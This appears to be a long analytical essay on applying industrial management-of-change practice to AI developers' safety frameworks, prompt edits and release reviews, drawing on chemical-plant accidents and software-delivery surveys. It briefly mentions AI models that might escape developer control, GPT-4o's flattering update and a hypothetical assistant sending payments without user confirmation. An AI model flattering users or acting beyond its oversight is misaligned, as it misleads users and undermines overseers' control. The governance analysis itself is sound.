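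All three companies let their limits depend partly on what rivals do. This is much easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can already get dangerous help from one model gains little from a second, but a model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger even if another company's model is also unsafe. Similarly, a refinery can't justify removing a relief valve by pointing out that the refinery next door has none, because each can explode on its own. Google's policy partly reflects this difference. It lists what other public models can do as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but doesn't list that factor for models that could automate AI research.

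### Who approves a revision, and who hears first

| | Anthropic's scaling policy | OpenAI's governance framework | Google's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Any of seven named officers or groups | Not named |
| Who decides | The board, in consultation with the Trust | The legal department runs the process; two board-level bodies see material updates "for oversight" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the update |
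| When the public hears | On or before the effective date | Within 30 days after a material update | No deadline given |

Anthropic's procedure is the clearest. It sends every revision to the board, which is appropriate if the approver should match the hazard. But one of the two people who propose revisions is the chief executive, who is under the most commercial pressure, and the Trust is consulted but has no veto. OpenAI's phrase "for oversight" doesn't make clear whether either body can refuse an update. Google doesn't name an approver. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, points out that the new governance section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

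The same reviewer noticed that the document now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind". Google's changelog omits this edit, although the edit could affect who is responsible for following the policy. Version 3.1 was the first edition without a press release. Google instead added a passage about the new levels to a post that Google DeepMind (2025) had published the previous September, where few people would look for news.

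Anthropic also gave no advance notice of its most important revision, version 3.0, which it announced on the day it took effect (Anthropic, 2026). The company's rule allows this because it requires publication only "prior to or on" the effective date.

Anthropic does better with its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude. It published *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and the full new policy on October 8, five weeks before the policy took effect on November 12. Anthropic had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules against this were spread over four sections, so it combined them into one that covers both political and commercial deception. It also added controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own, and rules on abusive behavior toward its models.

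Anthropic describes most of these updates as clarifications, but it loosened some rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the policy no longer places a blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude for personalized vote targeting, and no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use. The new policy took effect shortly after the US midterm elections, so the vote-targeting change came too late for those campaigns.

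Five weeks' notice gives a marketing firm time to close a network of sites that the new section forbids. Notice of a looser rule helps people who aren't Anthropic's customers, such as voters who dislike personalized targeting. They have no software to adjust, but they or their advocates can object before the change. The same reasoning applies more strongly to catastrophic risks, because nearly everyone is exposed to them. Oddly, Anthropic gave its customers five weeks to prepare for new rules on fake websites but gave the public no notice that it was withdrawing its commitment to pause.

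### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework.

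The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to assess its safety framework at least every 12 months and to keep a changelog that gives each version's number and date and explains how and why it changed. The company must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. New York lawmakers reworked their state's RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so the act should impose a similar duty to publish and justify changes when it takes effect, which is due on January 1, 2027.

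OpenAI's governance framework includes these duties in a section titled "Framework change management". OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and record material changes and their justifications in a changelog that it publishes within 30 days.

The legal deadlines run from the date of the change, whereas OSHA requires employers to finish their review before making a change. A developer could loosen a threshold on the first of the month, release a model under it on the tenth, and publish its justification on the thirtieth. The developer would also decide, at least at first, whether the change was material, and nobody outside the company has to approve the new limit. California's fine for breaking one's own framework therefore applies to whichever version is in force that day.

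The duty to justify changes may also not cover the policies people read most closely. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. If the duty applies only to the compliance document, a company could loosen its voluntary policy without having to explain the change to the state. Google doesn't appear to have split its framework this way, which the GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed.

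### Whether a company can bind itself

A company that can amend its own limits can always comply with them by amending them, so critics conclude that such limits don't bind it. A limit matters most when following it would hurt the company's business, for example when a finished model is waiting and a rival has just released a better one. That is also when the company has the strongest motive to decide that the limit was badly drafted. If it can then change the text in a day, outsiders could rely on the old text only as a statement of what the company intended at the time.

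Readers of Anthropic's policy had some reason to think it was stronger than that. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause unilaterally, and says that Anthropic was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. Anthropic has no equivalent constraint, because its chief executive and board can revise the policy.

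Supporters of changing these policies reply that fixed limits become obsolete. The person who led Anthropic's rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, partly because some old requirements seemed to distort the company's safety work. Google expects its own framework "to evolve substantially" as research improves. A company that fears being stuck with a bad limit may also write a weaker or vaguer one from the start.

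Anthropic's first year under its policy offers evidence for both positions. In a review published in October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, because frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. That reason may well be right, but outsiders can't tell the change apart from a company relaxing a rule it had just broken. The policy also required evaluations that could show a sixfold safety margin as models grew. Anthropic found that nobody yet had techniques to establish such a margin with confidence, so even a firm promise to keep to it would protect nobody.

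The argument that limits become obsolete justifies having a way to amend them, but not amending one just before a decision that depends on it. A company could let stricter limits take effect immediately but delay looser ones for 60 days, and apply the looser ones only to models whose testing had not yet begun. It could still correct a bad limit, but not in time to release the model that the limit had blocked. The drawback is that a harmless model might occasionally have to wait two months. In such cases the company could grant a variance, which would at least leave the limit in place for the next model.

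### The threshold for automated AI research

In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up its own development, while the company was close to reaching it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the normal pace for reasons that probably include automated research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 each year, because computing power and efficiency each triple. Two years' progress in one would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

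The original February wording referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, a reading Anthropic ruled out in April. In July it also ruled out cases where AI doubles progress only relative to what would have happened without it. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI only keeps it at the old pace, that doesn't count, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating further.

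Both edits resolved an ambiguity and made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic called the April changes mostly clarifications, though it also acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in its changelog. The company gave reasons for both edits, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the updated threshold. Still, a critic who expected companies to move limits as they approached them would have predicted edits like these.

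The measurements were also close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's public documents with a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted report. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the report's private figures that the factor was 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the revised text took effect, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress that finely, so the answer depended on Anthropic's judgment.

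On November 10, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it could easily have gone on saying that it was just below it. It based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which the revised text allows because it covers doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

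This is good evidence that a company will not always redraw a limit to stay under it. The July exclusion probably made no difference, because it concerns flat or slowing progress and Anthropic was reporting faster progress. But outsiders can't check the determination, since METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news reached the public through a document for investors.

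The critics have the stronger case on what Anthropic had to do once it met the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, it had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Under the current one, its plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behavior, and externally reviewed reports. These plans are substantial, and some were under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished one related goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But none of these plans requires a halt. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when those competitors have strong safeguards of their own. The February revision was therefore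 the decisive one, because it changed what crossing a limit would require.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable. A company can evidently hold back without a rule that forces it to. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary ones that it hopes to formalize over time. Until it does, it could presumably resume releases without amending any policy. Amodei also proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which Anthropic's board could not revise.

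## Whether formal change control prevents failures

Management of change costs a company time on every edit it covers, so the company needs some reason to think it works. The case for adopting it rests on four premises:

1. Unreviewed changes cause a substantial share of serious failures.
2. Review would have caught many of those failures.
3. A company can keep review from decaying into paperwork.
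4. The harm avoided exceeds the cost of the delay.

The argument needs all of them. A review that has decayed into paperwork, for instance, catches nothing and still causes delay.

### How often changes cause accidents

*The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) examined 630 chemical accidents that could be linked to process safety management, out of more than 1,000 from American, European, Japanese and German databases covering 1990 to 2015. Of their 1,633 causes, 149 (9.1%) were failures of MOC. Five other elements of process safety management accounted for more: hazard analysis (17.7%), operating procedures (17.6%), employee participation (11.5%), training (11.3%) and equipment upkeep (10.1%).

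The paper also describes the 9.1% as a share of accidents, but it is a share of causes, and the average accident had 2.6 causes. If each MOC failure belonged to a different accident, MOC played a part in about 24% of the 630 accidents. As a share of the 1,000 or more accidents before screening, the figure would be below 15%, provided the screening removed no MOC failures. Both figures are substantial, but far below the 80% of large-scale incidents that Piong and colleagues cite from an earlier paper without giving a sample or a definition.

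These numbers only partly support the premise about unreviewed changes, because a "failure of MOC" can mean a bad review as well as a missing one. Most of the failures also involved changes to equipment. Of the 149 failures, 68 involved modifications that someone had requested, often to raise production, and 46 involved changes made after a breakdown. Only 12 involved administrative changes, the category that includes rewritten procedures and is closest to what an AI company edits. That may be an undercount, since investigators can see a new pipe more easily than a reworded instruction.

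Accident reports alone can't give a failure rate per change, because they don't cover the changes that went well. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 changes and reviews 900 of them. Nine of the reviewed changes cause accidents, and so do three of the unreviewed ones. Someone who reads only the 12 accident reports will see that three quarters of the accidents followed a review, and may conclude that review is useless. But 1% of the reviewed changes caused accidents, compared with 3% of the unreviewed ones. Even that comparison could mislead, because plants tend to review their riskier changes more carefully.

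Data from financial firms include the total number of software changes, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, analyzed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for major changes but only 1.5% for emergency ones. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency.

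Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that changes were the root cause of 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers, but 24% of the high-severity ones. Changes therefore cause a large share of serious failures, at least in finance. It is less clear whether review prevents these failures, because many of the changes that failed had already been reviewed.

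### Whether review would have caught them

The chemical industry cases that support review mostly involve changes that nobody reviewed properly, such as the bypass at Flixborough. Investigators could name a calculation or test that would have exposed the danger. They had hindsight, but some of the checks were routine enough that a competent engineer would probably have done them without it.

In the AI cases, by contrast, review seems not to have prevented failures. Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code passed weeks of testing, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its launch evals. But it may be hasty to conclude that review works for changes to piping and not for changes to text.

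If a company tests everything it releases, all its failures will have passed the tests, so those failures don't show that testing is ineffective. Suppose its staff write 100 harmful edits in a year and review stops 80 of them. Outsiders will hear about some of the 20 that passed review, but never about the 80. The AI regressions show which faults get through, mostly ones that no test was designed to measure, but they are almost no help in estimating what share of faults review catches. The two Grok edits that went live without review in 2025 are better evidence that review prevents failures, since a colleague who read the line about Musk and Trump would have had a good chance of stopping it.

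A company could measure its own catch rate by planting faults. It would write 50 edits that it knows to be harmful, mix them with ordinary ones, and submit them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. A block would keep the planted edits from going live. If the reviewers stop 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and not to kinds of fault the company hadn't thought of.

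Something similar occasionally happens unintentionally at a refinery or chemical plant, when several teams examine the same change over the years and reach different conclusions.

### The Williams Geismar explosion

On June 13, 2013, an explosion at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers. According to CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a change made 12 years earlier had made the explosion possible.

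The plant makes ethylene and propylene, which go into plastics. Two reboilers heated one of its distillation columns. In each reboiler, hot water ran through tubes inside a steel shell and boiled the liquid propane around them. In the original 1967 design, both reboilers ran all the time and no valves separated them from the column, so one relief valve on top of the column protected all three vessels.

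Tarry material in the water gradually clogged the reboiler tubes, and cleaning them meant shutting down the column. Williams found that the column could run on one reboiler. In 2000 the company's managers approved $270,000 for valves on the column's two reboilers and four other heat exchangers, so that staff could clean one reboiler while the other ran. Workers installed the valves early in 2001.

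The new valves could also isolate a reboiler from the relief valve. If someone heated a closed reboiler that was full of liquid, the liquid would expand and nothing would relieve the pressure. Williams had many chances to notice and correct this hazard over the next 11 years.

| Date | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2001 | Pre-startup safety review | Reviewers left key questions blank on a 21-question form, including whether anyone had done a hazard analysis; managers approved it |
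| March 2 to April 6, 2001 | MOC review | Six departments filled in a checklist after the plant was already running with the valves; they saw no need to lock any valve open, write a new procedure or analyze the hazards |
| 2001 | Hazard analysis | The team considered someone closing the valves by mistake, and foresaw only a minor upset |
| 2006 | Hazard analysis | The team saw that the reboilers might burst, and recommended locking open at least one valve on each |
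| 2008 | Outside study of relief valves | An engineer found the same hazard and emailed Williams, which took no new action because it was relying on the 2006 recommendation |
| January 2010 | Follow-up | Williams marked the 2006 recommendation "Complete", although only the reboiler in use had a valve locked open |
| 2011 | Hazard analysis | The team trusted that record, listed both locks as safeguards, and rated a dangerous pressure "improbable" |
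| May 2012 | Update of the drawing | A records coordinator wrote that only the reboiler in use was locked open; managers closed the item anyway |

Reboiler B had been on standby since maintenance in February 2012, and staff believed it contained nitrogen. At some point in the next 16 months, propane got in through a valve that leaked or that somebody had opened by mistake. The reboiler had no instrument that would have detected the propane.

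On the morning of the explosion, the flow of hot water dropped. An operations supervisor suspected that the reboiler in use was clogged and looked for the operations manager to discuss switching to Reboiler B, but the manager wasn't available. At 8:33 the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B while its propane valves were still closed. Williams had no written procedure for the job. About three minutes later the reboiler's shell, which was rated for 300 psi, burst at a pressure of at least 674 psi, and the propane caught fire. An operator died at the scene and the supervisor died the next day. Another 167 people reported injuries, most of them contractors on an expansion project, and the plant stayed shut for 18 months.

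The case supports the premise that review can catch dangerous changes. Teams in 2006 and 2008 found the hazard without new technology or an accident to guide them, because they were checking whether each piece of equipment had enough protection against pressure. The 2001 checklist listed one remedy, locking the valves open, and the reviewers marked it unnecessary. According to CSB, they concentrated on documents and maintenance for the new valves and neglected the effect on the rest of the process. A form for a prompt edit could fail in the same way if it requires reviewers to confirm that the safety evals have run but not to consider what the new line might lead the model to leave out.

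But finding the hazard didn't prevent the accident, because Williams carried out the remedy on the wrong reboiler and nobody checked. Locking a valve open was a change that needed its own MOC review and pre-startup check, and key operations staff apparently didn't know that. The person who ran the 2006 analysis mistakenly believed that both reboilers operated at once, which probably explains why the team chose locks. An AI company can make the equivalent mistake by closing a ticket that reads "add the warning to all prompts" when only the main product's prompt has it. Someone should have to open the live prompts and check.

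### Keeping review from becoming paperwork

The 2001 review at Geismar was paperwork from the start. Williams completed it to satisfy a regulation, after the valves were in use. *Common Failures in Management of Change* (Clarke, 2019) suggests that this is common. Clarke, who had inspected plants for insurers for nearly 25 years, doubted that he saw any element of process safety "abused more frequently", except possibly work permits. This is one engineer's impression, but he has seen many more plants than most plant managers have.

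Financial firms have similar trouble with change advisory boards, the committees that approve changes to a company's software. The boards in the FCA's sample approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that some had never rejected one. A board can review carefully and still approve most changes, because staff may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. Still, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, so the boards were not stopping everything they should have. The FCA thought that some boards kept changes from conflicting with each other but did not judge whether each one was safe.

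How often reviewers alter a change is a more useful measure than how often they reject one. If reviewers at an AI company approve 200 prompt edits in a row without altering a word or asking for another test, either the edits were all excellent or the reviewers are not reading them.

Release software can block an edit if the form has a blank answer or the approval is missing, and either rule would have stopped the Williams valve change in February 2001. But it can't prevent six departments from ticking the wrong boxes. A company can therefore prevent decay in the timing and completeness of reviews, though their quality depends on the reviewers' attention. The company could at least detect lapses in attention by planting faults for reviewers to find.

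### Effects that take years to appear

Long delays like the one at Geismar have happened elsewhere. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023), a one-page warning for plant workers, describes a tank explosion that killed four people at a British refinery in June 2011. More than ten years earlier, the refinery had rerouted a waste stream into the tank to recover amine, a useful chemical. Flammable liquid came with it and collected on top. Some operators knew this and occasionally drained it off, but the refinery had never documented the new route. In 2011 a crew was emptying the tank for maintenance under a permit that didn't mention flammable liquids. Their vacuum truck's hose built up a static charge, which probably set off the explosion.

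A year without an accident is weak evidence of safety, because a hazard that causes an accident once every 12 years on average has a 92% chance of causing none in its first year. The delay between a change and an accident also distorts the accident counts. By the time something explodes, the original change may be hard to trace, and the investigation may stop at the last person who operated a valve.

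AI products encounter rare events much sooner than an industrial plant does. A fault that affects one conversation in a million can appear on the first day if the product handles several million conversations a day. But some faults depend on conditions that don't exist yet. Suppose a team adds the line "Assume the user has already confirmed" to the prompt of an assistant that only writes text. The line prevents a few irritating questions and does no harm. A year later, another team lets the assistant send payments, and it may now send them without asking the user to confirm. No soak period or staged rollout for the original line would have revealed this problem, because the assistant couldn't send payments then. Someone is most likely to catch it by reading the whole prompt when reviewing the payment feature, with a record that explains why the line is there.

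### What software surveys say about approval

The strongest evidence against formal approval comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that joined Google. DORA surveys people who work in software about their practices and results. DevOps is an approach in which the people who write software work closely with those who run it.

An early survey in this series drew more than 9,200 responses. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), written by one of the survey's authors, reports that approval from outside the team slowed delivery significantly compared with peer review, "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which drew on several years of this research, found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had no correlation with the share of changes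 that failed. It concluded that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined the question in more detail, with almost 1,000 respondents. It used a statistical method to sort teams into four groups, from elite (20% of teams) to low (12%), based on how often they release software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of their changes fail. Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. DORA looked for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes and found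 no evidence of one.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against formal approval than it sounds. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a board that adds three weeks to every change pushes a team toward the low group even if it does its job perfectly. The relevant measure for safety is the share of changes that fail. Puppet Labs' earlier *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) found that this share did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing, which few people would call useless. If the measure can't detect the benefit of testing, its failure to detect a benefit from approval is weak evidence that approval doesn't prevent failures.

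### What a correlation can show

DORA's 2019 study was cross-sectional, meaning it surveyed each person once and compared people with one another. It could show that approval boards and poor results go together, but not which came first. DORA observes that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, in which case the failures cause the boards.

A third factor could also cause both the boards and the failures. A bank with a 30-year-old payment system is likely to have a board, and its changes are likely to fail more often because the system is old. DORA controlled for industry, company size and years of experience, but its list of controls doesn't include the age of the technology. Respondents also reported both their practices and their results, so someone frustrated with the board might have answered every question more negatively. DORA recruited them through mailing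 lists, social media and its colleagues, which it says probably limited the sample to organizations already familiar with DevOps.

The surveys are still some evidence that boards don't prevent most failures, since several rounds of research found no sign that they do. DORA's data also supported a plausible way that approval could do harm, in which more approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches fail more. A team that edits a prompt every working day and waits a month for approval will release about 20 edits together. If the product then gets worse, the cause could be any one of those edits or an interaction within any of the 190 possible pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had this problem on a smaller scale, since it combined changes that had each looked good alone.

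The FCA's data came partly from records of actual changes, which is an advantage over asking people to estimate their failure rates. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from change, according to Simmons & Simmons. So did firms that released small changes often and automated the process. These are correlations too, and the firms with fewer incidents may simply be better run overall. But they suggest that firms can combine good governance with speed, and that the problems with change boards come more from requiring a committee's approval than from formal control itself.

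Later evidence makes controls look more important. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), a survey with nearly 5,000 responses, found that AI adoption went with less stable software delivery. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to AI speeding up the writing of software, with the extra changes causing instability where testing and version control are weak. The report has the usual limits of a survey, and this explanation of the correlation is a theory. If it is right, AI companies that use their own models to write prompts and code have less time for meetings than other firms but a greater need for change control.

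### When the delay is worth it

The premise about cost can't be true or false of every change. A review pays for itself when

p × c × H > D

Here p is the chance that the change is harmful, c is the share of harmful changes that the review catches, H is the harm such a change does, and D is the burden of the review, including what users lose by waiting.

The FCA's rates give a rough idea of p, the chance that a change fails without an additional review, since most firms already had some checks in place. For an average change, p is 0.016, so a review that catches a quarter of the bad changes is worth doing when a failure costs more than 250 times as much as the review. For a major change, p is 0.038 and the threshold falls to about 105 times. If the review catches only one bad major change in 20, the threshold rises to about 530 times. A good review is therefore worth doing for many ordinary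 changes, but a careless one is worth doing only for the most dangerous. AI companies would need their own figures, which nobody has published.

A review before the change at Geismar would clearly have been worth the time. A competent engineer could have found the hazard in days, and the explosion killed two people and closed the plant for a year and a half. But delaying a correction to a product name by a week has no benefit.

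Defenders of MOC respond to the software evidence by arguing that peer review and automated tests are change control too. They are largely right. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague approve each change, that the team's software record the approval, and that automated tests run on everything. It also recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and warns against treating all changes alike. OSHA's rule requires none of the things DORA objects to. It doesn't mention a board, and OSHA suggests a simple checklist for minor changes. A company that followed DORA's advice and also wrote down the reason for each change would satisfy most of the MOC rule.

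This reply can't be tested, though, if defenders count every practice that works as change control and every failure as a lack of it, so they should say which controls they mean. The surveys give a company good reason not to send routine edits to a distant committee, but much less reason to drop the outside approver for an edit about self-harm or the removal of a safeguard. DORA counts a change as failed when it degrades a service and someone has to repair it, a measure that may miss a chatbot giving dangerous advice. A peer on the same team also shares the author's deadline and so may feel the same pressure to approve the edit.

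An AI company could settle part of this with a randomized experiment, which wasn't possible in the surveys. It would send all its high-risk edits to an outside approver and randomly assign moderately risky ones to peer review alone or to peer review plus an outside approver. It would then count the edits in each group that it had to reverse or repair. If 3.8% of edits fail with peer review alone and adding an outside approver halves that rate, the company would need about 1,200 edits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of prompts could collect that many within a year or two. The count would miss failures as rare and slow to develop as the one at Geismar.

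## What each control demands of an organization

A company that wants change control needs people to keep running it on top of their other work. Some controls need little more than software most teams already have, while others stop working as soon as busy people stop paying attention. Chemical plants have run management of change since the early 1990s, so their experience is a fair guide to how much work it takes and which parts people neglect first.

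### The workload at chemical plants

*Models for Multi-Strata Safety Performance Measurements in the Process Industry* (Keren, 2003) reports a spring 2001 survey of 27 plants, which averaged nine management of change (MOC) requests a year for every ten employees. ProAct Safety's *How Effective Is Your Management of Change System?* repeats Ian Sutton's later rules of thumb of 250 requests a year for a site with 140 employees and 1,000 for one with 2,000, or about 18 and 5 per ten employees. The highest rate in Keren's survey, 37 per ten employees, also came from a small plant, so small organizations may handle more requests per person.

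A low number of management of change (MOC) requests can be a bad sign. Operational Sustainability, which sells MOC software, estimates in *Managing Change* (2021) that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant generates 200 to 2,000 requests a year. If a refinery that processes 100,000 barrels reported only 50, the company would suspect that staff were making changes without telling anyone. Keren found that plants usually had 10 to 40 maintenance work orders for each MOC request. One plant had 170, probably because people were treating changes as repairs. An AI company could similarly track how many prompt edits authors label as minor for each MOC request.

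The Irving Oil refinery in Saint John, Canada, handled about 500 change requests a quarter, with reviewers from 28 disciplines. *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) is unusually frank about the system's failures for a paper co-written by two of the refinery's employees. A few experts had to review most of the changes, which caused a backlog and rubber-stamping. Some staff deliberately left out reviewers who might object. Final approvers sometimes passed changes whose risks a reviewer had marked as intolerable. In other cases, people made the change first and then canceled the request.

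Irving replaced its paper forms with an electronic system in 2011. Tew and colleagues concluded that the real problem with the paper system had been "the lack of accountability and enforcement", which the new software didn't fix. The software could have helped more by requiring reviewers to complete a checklist. They mostly ignored it because it was optional, so Irving decided to make it mandatory.

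Backlogs are common elsewhere. Clarke has seen sites with hundreds or even thousands of open requests, many of which nobody intended to carry out. Hansen and Gammel (2008), two safety managers writing in *Professional Safety*, cite an estimate that a medium-sized plant can easily have more than 1,000. Clarke blames some of the backlogs on rules that require a HAZOP for every change. People then make small changes with no review.

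Temporary changes are handled no better. Clarke often hears that a hose is only temporary, then learns it has been there for months. Irving counted its expired temporary changes but didn't report how late they were, so a change one day overdue looked the same as one a year overdue.

In Keren's survey, 74% of plants reported that audits had found a need to improve their MOC programs, and a lack of training was a common finding. Only 56% gave new employees formal classes on MOC, and a few gave no training. *Practical experience with Management of Change reflecting upon incidents* (Laughland, 2018) reports that OSHA issued 92 citations over MOC when it inspected US refineries between 2007 and 2011. Of these, 39 were for failing to establish or implement the procedures, although the rule had been in effect for at least 15 years.

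Companies also tend to measure what is easy to count. Of the 43 that answered CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey* in 2013, 34 tracked overdue actions from audits. Only 17 tracked the share of audited changes that had followed the whole procedure, and 13 tracked the share that had gone through MOC before being made. The last measure is the most useful of these because it shows whether people are using the system at all, but someone has to look for changes made without a form.

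Most of these figures come from volunteers or from people who sell audits and software, and several are old, so they are better evidence of how programs decay than of how often they do.

### Eight controls in order of demand

The table orders the controls from least to most demanding, based on how much each one depends on people repeating a task when nobody would notice if they skipped it.

| Control | Staff | Tools | Habit | What software can do | Usual decay |
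|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeping versions | Any developer | Version control; a log of what was live | Save each edit separately, with a reason | Nearly everything except the reason | Reasons shrink to "update prompt" |
| 2. Rollback | An engineer on call | Stored prompts, models and settings | Rehearse it every few months | Restore the old version | Nobody rehearses, and the old model goes out of service |
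| 3. Automated tests | An engineer who writes evals | Test set and grader | Add a test after every incident | Run and score the tests | The tests no longer match how people use the product |
| 4. Staged rollout | Someone to read answers between stages | Software that splits users into groups | Wait, even when the launch is late | Widen the release, or pause it on an alarm | Stages get shorter and nobody reads the answers |
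| 5. Expiry of temporary changes | A named owner for each change | Expiry dates and alerts | Return to a problem that no longer hurts | Send reminders; test without the patch | Extensions become routine |
| 6. Independent approval | An approver from outside the team, and a deputy | A block on unapproved text | Read the text, and sometimes refuse | Check that an approval exists | The approver signs without reading |
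| 7. Multidisciplinary review | Three to six people with different expertise | Checklists and guide words | Prepare, attend and disagree | Pick the reviewers; suggest possible failures | The same experts get everything, or the awkward one gets nothing |
| 8. Audit | Someone who doesn't run the system | Records from the other seven controls | Compare records with the live product, and see repairs through | Compare live and approved text every night | Staff close findings on paper |

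Version control comes first because it works even when nobody is paying attention to it. Once a company has the old versions, restoring a prompt takes almost no extra effort, though keeping an old model ready to run is expensive. Automated tests also run by themselves, but someone has to keep adding to them or they will miss new faults, as OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery.

A staged rollout is harder because it delays every release. The team has finished its work and wants to launch, but has to wait while someone reads answers that will probably be fine. Expiry dates require people to return to an old problem after the pressure to solve it has gone. Software can send most of the reminders, so this should be easier for an AI company than it was for plants with paper records.

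Whether approval or review demands more of an organization is debatable. Refusing a colleague's or manager's edit takes more courage than attending a review. But a company can make a second signature compulsory, and the approver may need only a few minutes, whereas a review needs the full attention of several people at once. Irving had enough named reviewers but too few people trained to lead a formal hazard study, so it hired consultants.

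Audit comes last because it needs the records the other controls produce, no launch has to wait for it, and its findings can reflect badly on colleagues. In November 2014, a poison gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. DuPont had designed its own corporate process safety system, but the CSB found that the site hadn't implemented it effectively and that its auditing and corrective actions were deficient, according to Insurance Journal. The CSB also thought the bonus scheme might have discouraged workers from reporting incidents. An AI company that paid its product teams a bonus for having few rollbacks would also risk discouraging them from reporting incidents.

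More auditing isn't always better. Keren asked a panel of experts to score different audit intervals. For programs up to four years old, they rated auditing more than twice a year as worse than auditing twice a year. For older programs, they thought one audit a year was enough. Keren assumes they were worried about the burden of constant audits.

A control's place in this order doesn't indicate its value. At Flixborough, one competent reviewer probably would have stopped the restart, while perfect records of the bypass would not have made the pipe stronger. A company starting from nothing should still begin at the top of the table, because expiry dates and audits are impossible without a record of what is live. But it should ask a second expert about a dangerous edit even if the controls above review don't all work well yet.

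### When the organization itself changes

The people who run these controls can leave while every procedure stays the same on paper. At Irving, an employee responsible for counting heads on one floor in an emergency retired, and nobody reassigned the job. The refinery discovered the gap when no one did the count during a drill. Clarke gives a much worse example, in which Exxon moved engineers from its gas plant at Longford, Australia, to a head office about 200 km away. After an explosion and fire at the plant, investigators concluded that the lack of engineering oversight was a key contributor.

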